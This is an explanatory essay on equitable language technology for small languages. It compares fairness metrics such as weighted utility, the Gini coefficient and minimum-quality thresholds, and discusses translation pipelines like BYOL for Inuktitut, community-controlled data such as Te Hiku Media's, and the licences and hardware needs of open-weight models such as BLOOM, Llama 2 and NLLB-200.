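Small languages are far more exposed than large ones to bad machine-generated text. BLOOM's corpus contained roughly 20 million tokens of Yoruba, and a single computer generating 50 tokens per second could produce that much in less than five days. Adding the same number of bytes to the corpus's French text would increase it by less than 0.05%. Small languages also have fewer speakers who could spot and remove bad pages. Automatic checks are weak in these languages, and Alastruey and colleagues warn that systems can produce text that looks fluent but is unintelligible or unrelated to the requested language.

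In experiments, training on machine-translated text can harm open-weight models, but the size of the effect varies greatly. Alastruey and colleagues found that adding machine-made sentence pairs improved translation from the smallest languages only up to a point, even though they had first discarded translations that strayed from their source. Developers who collect translated web pages often can't filter them this way because they don't have the source text. In Bathla and colleagues' experiment, a model trained repeatedly on its own translations almost entirely stopped writing Odia.

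Both are controlled experiments, so they establish cause, but only under laboratory conditions. Conditions on the web fall somewhere between those of the two experiments. The outcome there depends on how much of the text in a language is machine-made, which neither experiment measured, and on how much new text people write. The habit that Daepp and Slaughter observed may worsen the outcome, because people who use English with a chatbot leave no text in their own language for developers to train models on.

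## What equitable access would require

Developers can't improve every language at once, so they have to decide which speakers come first. Researchers have proposed several measures of whether language technology serves people fairly, and these can favour different models. A community that wants better translation also has to choose how to get it, and licences rule out some options.

### Three ways to measure fairness

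One approach adds up the benefit to speakers. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, define the utility *u*ₗ of a system in language *l* as its score divided by the best possible score. Each language gets a weight that depends on its number of speakers, *n*ₗ, and an exponent τ. The overall benefit is the weighted sum:

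$$d_l^{(\tau)}=\frac{n_l^{\tau}}{\sum_{l'} n_{l'}^{\tau}},\qquad M_\tau=\sum_l d_l^{(\tau)}\,u_l$$

When τ is 1, every speaker counts equally, and when τ is 0, every language counts equally, however many speakers it has. The choice of τ therefore determines which languages deserve work first. Blasi and colleagues found that τ = 1 gives high priority to Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish, although current technology already serves them fairly well. Intermediate values prioritise languages such as Amharic, Bambara and Yoruba, and values near 0 prioritise small ones such as Warlpiri and Northern Sámi.

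Another approach asks for equal quality. *Differential Privacy, Linguistic Fairness, and Training Data Influence* (2023) defines fairness as zero variance in a model's error across languages. Khanuja, Ruder and Talukdar (2022), in *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology*, instead use the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. With the scores of *n* languages in order from the lowest, *y*₁, to the highest, *y*ₙ,

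$$G=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(2i-n-1)\,y_i}{n\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i}$$

*G* is 0 if all languages score the same and approaches 1 if a single language out of many has the whole benefit.

A third approach is to judge a model by its worst-served language. In *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?*, Choudhury and Deshpande (2021) apply an idea from the philosopher John Rawls and prefer the model whose lowest score is highest. They show that, under certain assumptions, this is also the safest choice for someone who wants a high average but doesn't know how to weight the languages, because the worst possible weights would put all the weight on the weakest language. Across thousands of languages, though, every current model is useless in at least one, so the lowest score can't separate the models. It is more practical to set a minimum usable quality and count the languages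 that reach it, as Alastruey and colleagues did with their threshold of 2.5 out of 5.

### Three models for one ministry

Suppose a country has three languages, with 80 million, 15 million and 5 million speakers, and a ministry has to choose one of three models. The ministry considers a translation usable if its utility is at least 0.4.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility, language with 80 million speakers | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
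| Utility, language with 15 million | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Utility, language with 5 million | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Average benefit per speaker (τ = 1) | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Languages with usable quality | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0 |

Model A gives the greatest total benefit across speakers, model B is the only one usable in every language, and model C is perfectly equal across languages, so the best model depends on which measure is used.

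Model C is worse than model B for everyone, so equality alone is a poor goal. Choudhury and Deshpande likewise argue that aiming for equal accuracy can lead a developer to choose a model that is worse overall. Choosing between A and B is harder because model A is better for 80 million people but useless to 5 million. Which model scores higher depends on how much extra weight small languages get. At τ = 0.4, the two models tie at 0.62.

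For public services, the minimum standard seems the most sensible of the three. The sum counts a rise in utility from 0.1 to 0.2 as equal to a rise from 0.8 to 0.9, but a translation that improves slightly and is still unusable helps no one. Blasi and colleagues acknowledge that real usefulness may not rise in proportion to scores.

### What the measures show about real languages

The measures differ just as much when applied to real-world figures. SIL estimates that 88% of people speak one of the 200 largest languages. If those 200 had perfect systems and the other 6,800 had none, the average benefit would be about 0.88 per person but only 0.03 per language. The Gini coefficient would be 0.97, since it equals 1 − *k*/*n* when *k* of *n* languages have equal scores and the rest have zero.

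That formula also reveals a weakness in published Gini figures. Khanuja and colleagues covered 23 languages used in India, including English, and scored any language without a test set as zero. In one task, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy ranged from 74% to 79% across three models, but the Gini coefficient was 0.88 for all of them. Only three of the 23 languages had a test set for the task, so the coefficient couldn't have fallen below 0.87 even if each model had scored the same on all three. When the team counted only languages with test sets, the coefficient was about 0.05. The team takes the unchanged 0.88 as a sign that better averages mostly help languages that are already well served, but the figure mostly measures missing tests, which the team rightly wants to fix first.

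*GlobalBench* (Song, Cui and colleagues, 2023), a leaderboard for language technology, had the same problem on a larger scale. For machine translation, it reported a benefit of 0.0485 per speaker and 0.0002 per language, with a Gini coefficient of 0.9987. It had translation results for only 60 of the 6,671 languages it counted. These figures are weak evidence about the translation systems that existed at the time, because NLLB-200 had already been available for almost a year.

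Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, counted models instead of comparing test scores. They covered 6,003 languages on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The counts had a Gini coefficient of 0.910, which rose to 0.966 when they left out multilingual models and datasets. English gained up to 50,000 models in a year, while the languages at the bottom gained about four. The number of speakers explained only 30% of the variation. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, had as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million.

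Occhini and colleagues conclude that the divide is widening exponentially. Their data support this for the number of models, but not for what speakers can do with them. Another thousand English models don't make Igbo translation worse, and the number of languages that the best system can roughly understand doubled between 2022 and 2026. Model counts are better evidence of where developers put their effort. Nearly all of the 116 languages with the most models are official languages of a state or an international body, which suggests that government support matters a great deal.

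### One large model or a small translator

A general-purpose model that handled Yoruba well would be most convenient for its speakers, because they could ask it questions and have it explain a letter as well as translate it. Alastruey and colleagues conclude that tuning a finished model can't make up for limited language coverage in its main training text and vocabulary, so developers would have to include languages like Yoruba from the start. Few organisations can afford to train such a model, so speakers depend on the priorities of a handful of companies.

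The main objection is that a long list of supported languages can hide poor translation quality in some of them. Occhini and colleagues use the term "representation washing" for claims of coverage that don't hold up in critical areas such as healthcare. BLOOM's listing of Yoruba is an example. Developers could answer much of this objection by publishing a score for every language they list, even when the score is low.

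Khanuja and colleagues found that models built for Indian languages generally did better on those languages than a global model, but they warn that splitting the work among many regional models raises maintenance costs. How developers spent their budget for training examples also mattered. For a task that involves finding names in text, 1,000 examples spread evenly over seven languages gave a benefit per speaker of 74.1 out of 100, compared with 70.5 for 10,000 examples in English.

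Small specialised models can match much larger general ones at translation and need far less hardware. They suit a clinic or a school that mainly needs to translate documents. But a translation model can't tell a parent how much medicine to give a child, so it provides only part of what English speakers get from a chatbot. Shrinking the model also reduces quality, and the 1-billion-parameter version of OMT-LLaMA lost the most quality in the hardest languages.

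### Asking the question in English

A translator can also work with a strong general model, translating the user's question into English and the model's answer back into the user's language. In *BYOL* ("Bring Your Own Language"), a framework from Microsoft, Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026) recommend this approach for languages with fewer than 5 million words in the web corpus FineWeb-2. For languages with between 5 million and 2 billion words, they recommend continued pretraining, which they tried on Chichewa, a language of Malawi, and Māori.

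They tested the translation route on Inuktitut, an Inuit language of Canada. They trained two small translation models from scratch, one for each direction, on the proceedings of Nunavut's legislature, children's books, news articles and back-translated text. These are average BLEU and ChrF++ scores over four test sets:

| System | Inuktitut to English | English to Inuktitut |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, five examples in the prompt | 14.8 / 35.7 | 5.6 / 29.2 |
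| Azure Translator | 29.2 / 48.5 | 11.9 / 43.5 |
| BYOL | 32.8 / 51.2 | 16.3 / 45.7 |

The team then used Global MMLU-Lite, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions that human experts had translated into Inuktitut. They gave three closed OpenAI models the questions in English, in Inuktitut, and in the English that their translator produced from the Inuktitut. Accuracy was more than 50% lower in Inuktitut than in English. Translating the Inuktitut questions into English recovered only part of this loss, raising accuracy by 14.6% for GPT-4o, 14.4% for GPT-4.1 and 11.5% for GPT-5.

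The experiment tested only one of the two translation steps a user would need. The answer to a multiple-choice question is a letter, so the team never had to translate an answer back into Inuktitut. Judging by the table, that direction is harder, although BLEU exaggerates the difference because Inuktitut words are long. Errors in the two steps also compound. If 80% of questions and 70% of answers kept their meaning, and the errors were independent, both would keep their meaning in only 56% of exchanges.

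Some errors are hard to notice. If a Swahili speaker asks whether a clinic is open at *saa tatu* (nine o'clock) and the translator writes "three o'clock", the model may give a correct answer about the wrong time. English also lacks distinctions that other languages require, such as different forms of "you" for one person or several, or for a child or an elder, so the translator has to guess which form to use when translating the answer back.

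The translator also needs training data. Inuktitut has an unusually good source in its bilingual legislature, but most languages have almost no translated text. This route is therefore often unavailable to the languages with the least text, for which Zamir and colleagues designed it. Where a decent translator exists, its users benefit whenever the English model improves.

### Data that speakers control

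Speakers can also collect the data and build the models themselves. Khanuja and colleagues cite Masakhane, a network of researchers working on African languages, as a prime example of data collection that involves the community. They also cite research in which low-income rural workers in India produced good data while earning extra income. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in northern New Zealand, built speech-recognition software from recordings that its community contributed. It shares data under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, that is meant to ensure any use benefits Māori.

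The strongest argument for community-led data collection is that people who know the language choose the texts, notice mistakes and decide what to leave out. They can also refuse uses they dislike, which they can't do when developers crawl public pages without asking the people who wrote them. For a small language, a crawl may take much of what the community has put online, including stories or prayers that people posted for one another. A company can then sell a service in that language without giving its speakers any say or share of the income.

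Occhini and colleagues point out that a United Nations declaration recognises Indigenous peoples' right to revitalise, use, develop and transmit their languages. This right supports community control in principle, but doesn't settle whether a developer needs permission to train on a public web page.

The same project can work with a local government on one language and gather data on its own for another. The government of Nunavut helped Zamir and colleagues translate test questions into Inuktitut and collect new sentence pairs. The team trained its Māori model on text from the web and on English pages it had translated by machine.

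The main objection to community projects is that they are slow and small. Fluent speakers who can translate are scarce, and each project has to pay for its own software and maintenance. Strict consent rules could also leave a language out of the large models that many of its speakers want to use now. Speakers may disagree about this, and it isn't always clear who can give permission for a language.

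Open data also creates a conflict. If a community publishes its sentences under an open licence, anyone can use them, including the companies it wanted to keep out, but if it keeps them private, other people's models won't improve. It can avoid part of this conflict by downloading an open-weight model, training it on its own data and keeping control of the result.

### What open weights provide

If anyone can download a model's weights, a hospital can translate letters from patients on its own computers, which helps keep the letters private. No supplier can withdraw the model or change it without notice.

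They also allow kinds of adaptation that a paid service usually doesn't. Zamir and colleagues started with Gemma 3, which Google publishes both in a basic version, *G*, and in one tuned to follow instructions, *G*ᵢ. They trained the basic version further on Chichewa to get a specialist model, *E*, and then combined the weights of all three:

$$M=G+\alpha\,(G_i-G)+\beta\,(E-G)$$

The first bracket is what Google's tuning changed, and the second is what the Chichewa training changed. The team set α to 0.4 and β to 0.6. The Chichewa training had made the model worse in many other languages and undone much of its safety training. In the 4-billion-parameter version, the score on ToxiGen, an English test of toxic language, fell from 81 to 42, and combining the weights brought it back to 78. The safety tests were only in English, so they don't show how the model behaves in Chichewa, and the team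 calls for safety data in each language.

Being able to download a model doesn't mean being allowed to use it for everything. The three best-known open-weight models of the early period have quite different terms:

| Model | Main restrictions in the licence | What the developers disclosed about the training text |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | Forbids a list of uses, including medical advice | The sources and the amount of text in each language |
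| Llama 2 | Forbids using its output to improve other language models; companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission | Little beyond the share of each larger language |
| NLLB-200 | Forbids commercial use | The sources and how the team collected them |

These terms affect the uses that matter most to speakers. It is unclear whether translating a hospital's instructions counts as medical advice under BLOOM's licence. Llama 2's terms prohibit distilling it into a different model. NLLB-200 is often the best choice for a small language, but its terms prevent a local company from selling a translation service built on it. The forum post *No Language Left Unlocked dataset* argues that the non-commercial terms make NLLB-200 unusable for most open-source projects. It presents a project that translates large amounts of text with NLLB-200 so that others can train models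 with fewer restrictions. The post doesn't resolve the legal question of whether this gets around the licence.

Hardware also limits access. At the usual two bytes per parameter, BLOOM needs about 352 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 gigabytes, or 4 if the user compresses the weights to half a byte each, usually with some loss of quality. For this reason, Khanuja and colleagues include memory use and speed on an ordinary processor in their definition of inclusion. In their name-finding task, the smaller version of one Indian-language model was more than twice as fast as the larger one and slightly more accurate, so a bigger model isn't always worth the extra computation.

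Open weights also don't reveal the training text. Without it, outsiders can't check whether a model has memorised a test set, and a community can't find out whether a developer used its writing.

The most capable system for small languages may not be open. Alastruey and colleagues argue that their models can translate well on modest hardware, and they encourage others to adapt their training methods. However, their paper and Meta's page about it (as of late November 2026) describe only the leaderboard and the main test sets as freely available, and neither announces a release of the model weights or gives a licence for them. The team built its models on freely available ones, but a university that wanted to reproduce the 8-billion-parameter version would have to repeat the whole training run.

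Meta has been more open with speech recognition than with translation. Meta AI (2025) released a speech-recognition system for more than 1,600 languages under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use and modification. Speech recognition is important for people who speak a language but don't read or write it. Alastruey and colleagues suggest feeding the system's output into their translation models, but outsiders can't build that combination without the translation weights.
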